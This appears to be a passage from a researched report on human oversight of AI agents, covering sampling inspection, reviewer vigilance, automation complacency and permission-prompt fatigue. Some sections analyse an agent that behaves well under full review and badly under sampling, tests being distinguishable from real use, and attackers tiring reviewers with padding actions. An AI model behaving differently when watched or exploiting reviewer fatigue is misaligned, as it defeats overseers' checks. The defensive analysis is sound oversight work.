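A remedy that takes less work is to have a second person examine every flag. In a sample of 2,000 actions, the reviewer above would raise about 115 flags, of which 16 are real errors. If the second person dismisses the other 99, the false alarm rate is effectively zero. The 16 confirmed errors are 0.8% of the sample, and dividing that by the detection rate of 80% gives the true error rate of 1%. The detection rate still has to be estimated, for example with seeded errors, which a later section covers.

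The correction also fails if the checker is hardly better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from the authors' own company, whose agent takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, flagged none of 100 test conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 defects. If a checker never flags anything, the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the observed rate are all zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

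### Where AI output breaks the assumptions

Dodge assumed that each unit was equally likely to be defective, independently of the others, a condition that quality engineers call statistical control. AI agents often violate this condition because an agent that misreads an instruction may get every later step wrong, producing a cluster of errors.

Clustering greatly weakens the zero-error bound. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 actions, 30 from each of ten agent runs, and finds no errors. If every run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the reviewer has made only ten independent checks, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26% instead of 1%. Checking one action from each of 300 runs would restore the 1% bound with the same number of checks. When that is impractical, the analysis has to account for the clusters. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026)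 develops tests that do this and remain valid under continuous monitoring.

In Dodge's plan, a long run of errors will almost certainly trigger full review before it ends, but a short run can go undetected. With a sampling fraction of 0.1, there is a 59% chance that none of the errors in a run of five is sampled.

A model update changes the process that produces the units. In OpenAI's data, the rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The US military's sampling standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows sampling only while all units have the same configuration and come from stable production. If either condition fails, inspectors must return to checking every unit. For an agent, this would mean restarting Dodge's plan after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Clean checks of the old version should not count towards a bound on the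 new one.

Restarting after known updates isn't enough, because software suppliers often don't announce updates, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues note. Misbehaviour rates also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within one release was larger than the typical change between releases, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A cumulative-sum alarm should therefore run continuously.

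Some harms, like the forty deletions in the earlier example, can't be seen in any single unit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The final reply could look polite, and a reviewer would see the danger only by comparing it with the cart and the allergy. A sample meant to find such harms has to consist of whole conversations or runs, which take much longer to check. If a run has 40 actions and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing 300 runs would take 100 hours, and finding no errors would show only that fewer than 1% of runs contain one.

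Unlike factory goods, an AI system might also change when an inspector is watching. Williams and colleagues gave an AI detector records of GPT-5.2 at work and asked it to tell tests from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The difference is therefore easy to recognise, but these results don't show how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

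Dodge's plan is vulnerable to an agent that behaves well during full review and badly during sampling. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still limits the remaining error rate when the process is not in statistical control, but to a different limit. Suppose an agent gets 100 actions right under full review, then gets every action wrong once sampling starts. If one action in ten is reviewed, the reviewer finds the first error after ten actions on average, and nine errors have already gone through. Nine errors in 110 actions is 8.2%, more than seven times the 1.09% ceiling for a steady process.

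To prevent this, the system should choose which units to review only after the agent has produced them, and should hide from the agent whether reviewers check every unit or only a sample. Timing can reveal this, because an agent that has to wait for approval after every action can infer that every action is being checked. Holding every action for the same short time, whether or not anyone reviews it, would remove that clue but slow the agent down.

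## Limits of sustained human attention

Sampling reduces the number of units a person has to check, but the person still has to recognise an error when one appears. People get worse at this the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they have less attention for each agent when they supervise several.

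### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as their watch went on.

Mackworth turned the operators' task into a laboratory test, which he published in 1948. A hand moved around a blank clock face in small, equal jumps, and the watcher had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. A session usually lasted two hours. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double jumps every half-hour. At one jump a second, about one jump in 150 (0.7%) was a double.

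*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of vigilance research for the designers of tank crews' work, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) includes results from three early laboratories, each using about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. Even the smallest of these declines matters for oversight, because a reviewer whose detection rate falls from 85% to 75% misses two-thirds more errors.

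Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### How fast detection falls and which tasks are worst

Later experiments found that, across many kinds of task, the decline in attention is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Reviewers may therefore spend most of a two-hour shift working with reduced attention.

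The pace of events has a particularly strong effect. When the harmless events between signals come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, because the watcher can't rest briefly between events. Tasks that require comparison with a remembered standard are usually harder to sustain than those where everything needed is in view, so reviewing an agent's log is usually harder to sustain when the reviewer has to remember the user's instruction.

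However, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues suggests that this rule is less reliable for text. With simple sights and sounds, the loss of sensitivity grew sharply with pace when people had to compare each item with a standard they remembered. With letters, numbers and other symbols, the loss grew with pace when the standard was in view, from almost none at the slowest rates to moderate at the fastest. Displaying the instruction beside the log is still sensible, but it won't protect a reviewer from a log that scrolls too fast.

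A watcher's detection rate can fall for several reasons. The watcher may become less able to tell a signal from a harmless event, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They may adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they demand stronger evidence before reporting anything. Or they may stop looking for a while. A stricter criterion and a lapse in attention both reduce false alarms as well as detections.

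Researchers still disagree about how much stricter criteria, losses of sensitivity, and lapses of attention each contribute to the decline in detection. Reviews in the 1970s found that a stricter criterion often explained the whole decline, but See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of these losses could be statistical illusions. If a watcher already makes almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower only the detection rate, and the usual calculation then wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. In a 2021 experiment, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three causes. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses.

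When reviewers' criterion for reporting an error becomes stricter during a shift, they will report fewer errors even if the agent is no better. The organisation overseeing the AI can then mistake reviewer fatigue for an improvement in the agent. Giving each reviewer a random mix of units from different times of day would at least prevent this mistake.

These findings apply most directly to people who watch a live log, a dashboard or a queue of alerts. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes one such group, network security analysts, who sift through large numbers of mostly false alerts. Most of the experiments used events that people could judge at a glance, and those in the 1995 analysis arrived between five and sixty times a minute. A reviewer who reads each agent action for 30 seconds sees only two a minute, and their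 performance may decline more slowly or for different reasons.

### Depleted resources or a wandering mind

One explanation for the decrement is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. The other is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. The first implies that reviewers need rest, and the second that they need more to do.

Several findings support the depletion account. People rate watching as more demanding than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning, and the ratings rise when signals are harder to see or events come faster. Stress hormone levels rise during a watch. In one study, self-reported fatigue more than doubled in 40 minutes. Faster events and irregular timing also harm performance more when the task places a load on memory, as the account predicts.

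The mind-wandering account better explains why a telephone call helped Mackworth's watchers, since a call gives no rest. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The evidence of lapses also fits mind-wandering. High workload ratings do not rule it out, because frustration is one of their main components and forcing oneself to attend to something dull is hard work.

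The most direct way to distinguish between the accounts is to give the watcher more to do. A heavier task should worsen the decline if resources are running out, and reduce it if the original task is too dull. The results are mixed. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, above which the decline returned.

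Both accounts are therefore probably right for different tasks. *The vigilance decrement* similarly concludes that no single theory will explain all the results. It also describes another explanation, that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If it is right, part of the decline comes from people adjusting to how rare signals are, which rest will not reverse.

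### Rare errors are easier to miss

Rare errors are harder to catch, whether or not the watch is long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

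Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger by people used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. This is a reason to give reviewers an undo button, but such slips can't easily explain the misses in radiology, where readers take longer over each image.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the later session was a test, which may have made them more careful, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

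When errors are rare, reviewers respond partly by requiring stronger evidence before they flag one. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, and people made more detections and more false alarms when signals were common. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong action will similarly tend to approve a doubtful one.

This makes a more reliable AI system harder to supervise, in that each error takes more work to catch. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment to 10,000 agent actions, assuming a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one.

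| Prevalence | Wrong actions | Share missed | Wrong actions missed | Reviews per error caught | Reviewing time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 2 | 1 minute |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 12 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 143 | 71 minutes |

The agent with a 1% error rate is still by far the safest, since only 30 errors get through. But cutting the error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, reduces the errors that get through only about fivefold. Most of the increase in reviewing time comes from errors being rarer. Even if the miss rate stayed at 16%, the reviewer would need 119 reviews to catch each error at a prevalence of 1%, and the low-prevalence effect raises that to 143. Looking for tools in an image is a different task from checking an agent's work, so the miss rates are only illustrative.

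The effect also means that experiments with many errors overestimate how well reviewers would perform when errors are rare. Half the requests in the consent ledger test were unsafe, so the 76% detection rate would probably be lower in an office where one request in a thousand is unsafe.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Supervising several agents adds the problem of being in the wrong place when something goes wrong. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple estimate for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and it works equally well for software agents. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one agent before leaving it to work. Neglect time is how long the agent can then be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. The number of agents one person can handle, called fan-out, is

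(interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time.

If an agent needs two minutes of attention and can then work alone for ten, the fan-out is 12/2, or six. While it works alone, the person has just enough time to deal with five others.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents need attention exactly one after another. In practice, two or three will often need it at once. A standard queueing model gives the resulting delays when interaction and neglect times vary randomly around the same averages.

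| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before an agent gets attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 2.9 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes |

With six agents, each one waits almost three minutes for a two-minute interaction. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that has paused for approval loses only time, but one that keeps working from a mistaken plan adds to the mistake.

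Interaction time also has to include the time the person needs to remember what the agent was doing. If that takes a minute, the interaction lasts three minutes instead of two, and fan-out falls from six to just over four. Neglect time is hard to measure for an AI agent because it depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. Fan-out also assumes that the person notices when an agent needs help and responds correctly.

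There is little direct evidence on whether people can sustain attention while supervising current agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They argue that agents increase the load on supervisors and shorten the time available to intervene, but they leave how well people supervise agents to studies with human participants.

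### The ParallelPilot experiment

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 software developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. The most common number was three agents, and none of the developers regularly found managing several agents effortless. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, or discovered that one had been waiting for an answer without their noticing.

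The researchers built a tool, ParallelPilot, to help with both problems. It identifies which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, keeps a summary of each agent's work, and shows every agent's status on one dashboard. When an agent needs an answer, its card starts blinking.

Sixteen developers then completed two short programming projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with their choice of ordinary Copilot tools. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The researchers varied which tools the developers used first and which project they used them on.

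| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (rating out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (rating out of 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
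| Feeling in control (rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and supervised about one more agent at peak. The last two differences were not statistically significant. The sample of 16 people was too small to rule out an effect of the tool on control, but any effect was much smaller than the effect on speed and awareness.

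The experiment shows that a good display can increase the number of agents a person keeps busy, but not that the person checks them any better, because the tasks did not require developers to review code or merge changes. The researchers confirmed that completed tasks matched real changes in the code, but did not measure how many errors the developers caught. If somebody must review each additional agent's work, the tool may simply move the bottleneck from tracking agents to verifying their output. The sessions were also too short to show much about a full day's supervision, and 15 of the 16 developers were relatively new to running agents in parallel.

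One developer who preferred working without the tool worried about giving up control and admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it. The next section covers this kind of reduced checking, caused by trust in the system.

### Turan's model of a reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions might let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a simulation. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, which here means the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

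*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With *C* = 25, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and staying at 20% from the 65th onward.

When fewer actions are sent to the reviewer, the guard wrongly allows more dangerous ones, but the reviewer is also less tired. Turan looked for the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

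| Capacity *C* | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending 64% of actions therefore lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, against 57% when the reviewer sees everything.

Turan simulated the human reviewer, assumed a fatigue curve, and labelled the 125 actions in the dataset by hand. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed curve. The actions were deliberately difficult, and about two-thirds counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

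Turan's simulation assumes a much steeper decline than the watchkeeping experiments found. At 30 seconds a review, the simulated reviewer goes from perfect to 20% reliable in 20 minutes, whereas one early laboratory measured a fall from 85% to 75%. With that milder decline, a reviewer who saw every action would still catch at least 75% of the dangerous ones, and no policy could catch more than 85%. Sending fewer actions could then gain at most ten percentage points, and the guard's own mistakes might easily cancel that gain. Turan's exact percentages should not guide a real system, although people who approve requests out of habit might decline faster than people watching a clock.

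The model is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. An attacker might send one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, the reviewer has seen 44 when the malicious one arrives, and has a 40% chance of letting it through. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer has seen 13, and the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer's reliability began to fall. Limiting how many requests one agent or user can send to the same reviewer would be a sensible precaution even if reliability falls more gradually than the model assumes.

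### Which remedies have the best evidence

Breaks have the strongest support. Both a half-hour break and very short interruptions reduced the decline in experiments, and they should help whether the cause is depletion or boredom. Turan's model does not include recovery. If breaks restored reliability, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who rested after every 25 reviews would never start to decline, so the model may overstate the case for sending fewer actions compared with scheduling more breaks.

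Attention declines quickly enough that it is reasonable to infer that watches should be shorter. Johnson and McMenemy tested soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty, found that the soldiers grew more tired and detected targets more slowly, and recommended a limit of one hour. An hour seems too long for detection alone, because most of the decline happens in the first half-hour. If a system needs constant watching, two people could alternate every 20 or 30 minutes, provided that each handover is brief and the next person knows what is unresolved.

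Rotation works less well if the other job is also tiring. In a simulated workplace with 12-hour days, people alternated one-hour watches with data entry. They became more drowsy and strained over the day and the week, especially when the data entry was heavy and the watch required comparison from memory. Sleep loss impairs detection most in the early morning, so an organisation whose agents run all night may do better to hold risky actions until the day shift than to rely on one tired reviewer at 4 a.m.

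Feedback improves detection, but giving it requires knowing which units were wrong. Planting known errors in the queue, which a later section covers, can make this feedback possible. It also makes errors more frequent, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first trained with frequent signals did better even after signals became rare.

Good indirect evidence supports giving reviewers fewer and more informative items. Doing so slows the pace of events and, if the removed items are mostly harmless, raises the share of errors among those that remain. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are wrong, and a filter removes 90% of the sound actions and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer's queue shrinks to 1,080 actions, of which 8.3% are wrong. Based on the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer would then miss about 17% of the errors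 in the queue instead of 30%. The reviewer would catch about 75 errors instead of 70, even though the filter removed ten, and the work would take nine hours instead of 83. If the filter removed 20% of the wrong actions, the reviewer would catch only about 66, so the benefit depends on how often the filter is wrong.

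## Automation complacency and habitual approval

Even a rested reviewer with a short queue may approve an agent's work without checking it properly, because the agent has usually been right or because every request looks like the last one. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier's invoice and states that the amount matches the purchase order. One user, busy with other work, no longer looks into payments because the agent has made no mistakes all month. This is automation complacency if the agent's error rate and the sums involved warrant more checking. Another user reads the request but shows automation bias by trusting the agent's statement instead of opening the purchase order. A third shows habituation by clicking "allow" without taking in the text, because it is the fortieth such prompt that day.

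| | Likely cause | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Other tasks compete for attention, and a steady record makes checking seem unnecessary | Less competing work, experience of the system failing |
| Automation bias | A ready-made answer takes the place of a search for evidence | Forming a judgement before seeing the answer |
| Habituation | Similar prompts appear often and rarely matter | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different |

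The log records the same click whatever led the user to approve, so an organisation can easily choose the wrong remedy. A brighter warning box might reach a user who has stopped reading requests, but it would do little for one who reads a request and believes it. Rest helps people who have watched for too long, but it doesn't directly address any of these causes.

### How steady automation reduced checking

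*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it describes as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

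For some participants, an automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with varying automation. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability, as well as high reliability, led people to check less.

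When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Most people who use AI agents are closer to the multitask condition, because they delegate work so that they can do something else. Having someone only watch the agent would remove the competition for attention, but it would use up much of the time the agent saves, and over a long shift the watcher would face the decline described in the previous section.

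In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when several tasks competed for attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. However, one kind of training did reduce complacency in a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. People who had experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some complacency remained. Showing new reviewers real mistakes by the agent they will supervise is therefore likely to work better than telling them to be careful.

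### What a 93% approval rate can show

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company says frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure alone cannot show that this has happened, because most of the requests may be sound. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each refuse 700 of 10,000 requests.

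| Reviewer | Requests that should be refused | Correctly refused | Sound requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but too cautious | 100 | 80 | 620 | 20 |
| Refuses at random | 1,000 | 70 | 630 | 930 |

All three have an approval rate of 93%. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine a sample of the requests independently, including approved ones. Users may also refuse a harmless edit because they want the work done another way.

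The 93% approval rate for Claude Code covers only the prompts that users saw. Users can set rules that always allow certain tools, and some turn off the prompts altogether. If users have already allowed the routine requests this way, the remaining ones are more doubtful than average, and the high approval rate is less reassuring. Anthropic doesn't break the rate down by user or type of request.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, fewer than half of survey respondents (47.7%) believed that they read permission requests carefully. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overestimate their own diligence. But some practitioners relied on a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits the damage an agent can do, and gave the agent more freedom there. Reading a request less closely is reasonable when the worst outcome is a broken file in a disposable folder.

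### Reviewers of agent-written code over seven months

A change in the same people's behaviour over time is better evidence of habitual approval than a single approval rate. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or comment on. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months, all in public projects with at least 100 stars, a mark of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub.

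| Measure | Start | End | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth of each reviewer's experience |
| Reviews asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Earlier and later half |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths, but only 6.7 points between the earlier and later halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests and mostly left comments without a decision, so approval became gradually more common but not automatic.

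Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects to see whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and agents' requests were about ten percentage points more likely to be approved. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, only 728 people appeared in both sets of reviews, and too few had enough data to compare how each person treated the two kinds of code. Developers may also have started giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones, which would lower the approval rate for human code even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

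The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because approval rose while comments fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those with stable approval rates commented about as often as before. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. This argument is weak because the number of comments depends partly on how many faults a reviewer finds. If the code improved, even a reviewer who read every line would approve more of it and comment less. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly inspect its code less.

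The longer waits are ambiguous too. They are measured from when the agent submits its code to when the review arrives, so they include time in the queue. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog, or may have left routine requests from agents until last.

Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is the best evidence against the explanation that the agents simply improved. If software updates had made the code better, the date should have mattered more. The typical request also didn't get smaller. But experience increases with time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and some of the individual estimates came from as few as ten reviews. Reviewers who themselves assign work to the agents might also learn to write clearer instructions, which would improve the code as they gained experience.

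The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can tell whether the additional approvals let through more faulty code or more good code.

### When checking less is the right decision

A person who keeps checking a reliable system as closely as an unreliable one wastes time that could go to riskier work. The earlier comparison between the cost of a check, *c*, and the loss it prevents also gives a point at which to stop. With *d* for the detection rate and *L* for the loss from an error, checking stops paying when the error rate falls below

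*c* / (*dL*).

The table uses the earlier example of a thirty-second check that costs 25 pence, and assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

| Loss from one error | Error rate below which checking costs more than it saves |
|---|---|
| £10 | 3.1%, or one in 32 |
| £100 | 0.31%, or one in 320 |
| £5,000 | 0.006%, or one in 16,000 |

If an agent improves from one error in 20 actions to one in 100, its user should stop checking the £10 actions and keep checking the rest. Checking less often overall would then be a sign of good judgement.

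Some behaviour fits this account. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

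That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show that the new strategy catches as many errors. An interruption may add a detail or change the plan rather than stop a mistake, and it may come after an irreversible action. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

The user also needs enough evidence to trust the agent. By the earlier rule for clean samples, 300 careful checks that find no errors are enough for the £10 actions, because they put the error rate below about 1%. To stop checking £5,000 payments on the same basis, the user would need about 48,000 such checks. Careless approvals don't count towards either total, because a user who misses every error has the same experience as one whose agent makes none.

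Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, careless approvals will count as successes, and training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not demonstrate this in a deployed system.

People in the flight simulations had other tasks to do, so they may have been sensible rather than complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in such a simulation and calculating the best one. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier results, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, so their behaviour was not simply an efficient response to good automation. This finding depends on the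 penalties in that simulation, though, and in the payments example an agent's reliability does affect which actions are worth checking.

### Data that would separate trust from complacency

To distinguish justified trust from complacency, an organisation needs to know both what the reviewer decided and how good the agent's work was. For code, independent experts could re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected requests without knowing the original decision or its date. They could also count how often developers later had to reverse or repair approved changes, although some faults take months to appear.

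| What to measure | If trust is justified | If reviewers are complacent or habituated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty work that reviewers catch, where errors are costly | Stays high | Falls with experience |
| Checking of high-stakes requests | Stays high while checking of trivial ones falls | Falls for both |
| Response when the agent gets worse | Checking increases soon after the first errors | Checking hardly changes |
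| Identical requests placed early and late in a session | Similar decisions | More approvals late in the session |

The last comparison works only if the organisation places the requests at random. Tiredness could also increase approvals late in a session, so comparing people who have seen many prompts with people who have worked equally long but seen few would help to separate habituation from tiredness. Seeded errors are a more direct way to measure what reviewers catch.

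Records of reviewers' behaviour can also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend longer on complicated work and ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their reading time is tracked can also inflate it by leaving a file open without reading it.

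### Fewer prompts

If people approve out of habit because they see too many prompts, removing some should help. Users of Claude Code can do this by sandboxing the agent, but Anthropic notes that each new capability then needs its own configuration. They can also turn off every prompt, which leaves no protection. The next section covers a third option, letting an automatic classifier make the decisions.

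*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested another approach, in which people set their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model allowed the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user. People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

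| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Setting rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but participants blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked, not because of an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The screening model produced slightly fewer prompts than the rules did, with a much smaller loss of protection, so the number of prompts cannot explain the difference. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already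 dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

Yan added participants to the rules group later without random assignment, so differences between the groups may partly explain the results. Some of the approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many users would welcome. A session of about 11 minutes also couldn't show what happens after months of prompts. But the people who saw every action spent only about eight seconds on each and still approved two in five of the unrequested ones, and habituation over months could hardly explain that.

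### Varied prompts

Changing a prompt's appearance is meant to stop people from responding to it automatically. The flight simulation supports this only indirectly, because the automation's reliability varied, not its display. Randomly moving a button also causes accidental clicks, and reviewers need longer for every decision when they can't find the recipient's name in its usual place.

Varying the prompt with the content of the request makes more sense than varying it at random. A payment to a new supplier could have a different layout from the monthly payment to a familiar one, with the new account number at the top. Reviewers can then use the change to spot an unusual request, whereas they may soon learn to ignore a random change of colour. But software has to decide which requests are unusual, and a request that it wrongly treats as routine will look even safer than before.

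### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Automation bias needs a different remedy, because a reviewer may read carefully and still give the agent's answer too much weight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the recommendation. For example, someone handling refund claims would read the customer's file and choose "pay" or "refuse" before seeing what the agent proposed.

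The method also produces data on whether the agent's answers sway reviewers. Suppose reviewers who judge first disagree with the agent on 6% of claims, but reviewers who see its answer first disagree on only 2% of similar claims. The gap suggests that seeing the answer is swaying reviewers, though someone still has to check who was right in the disputed cases.

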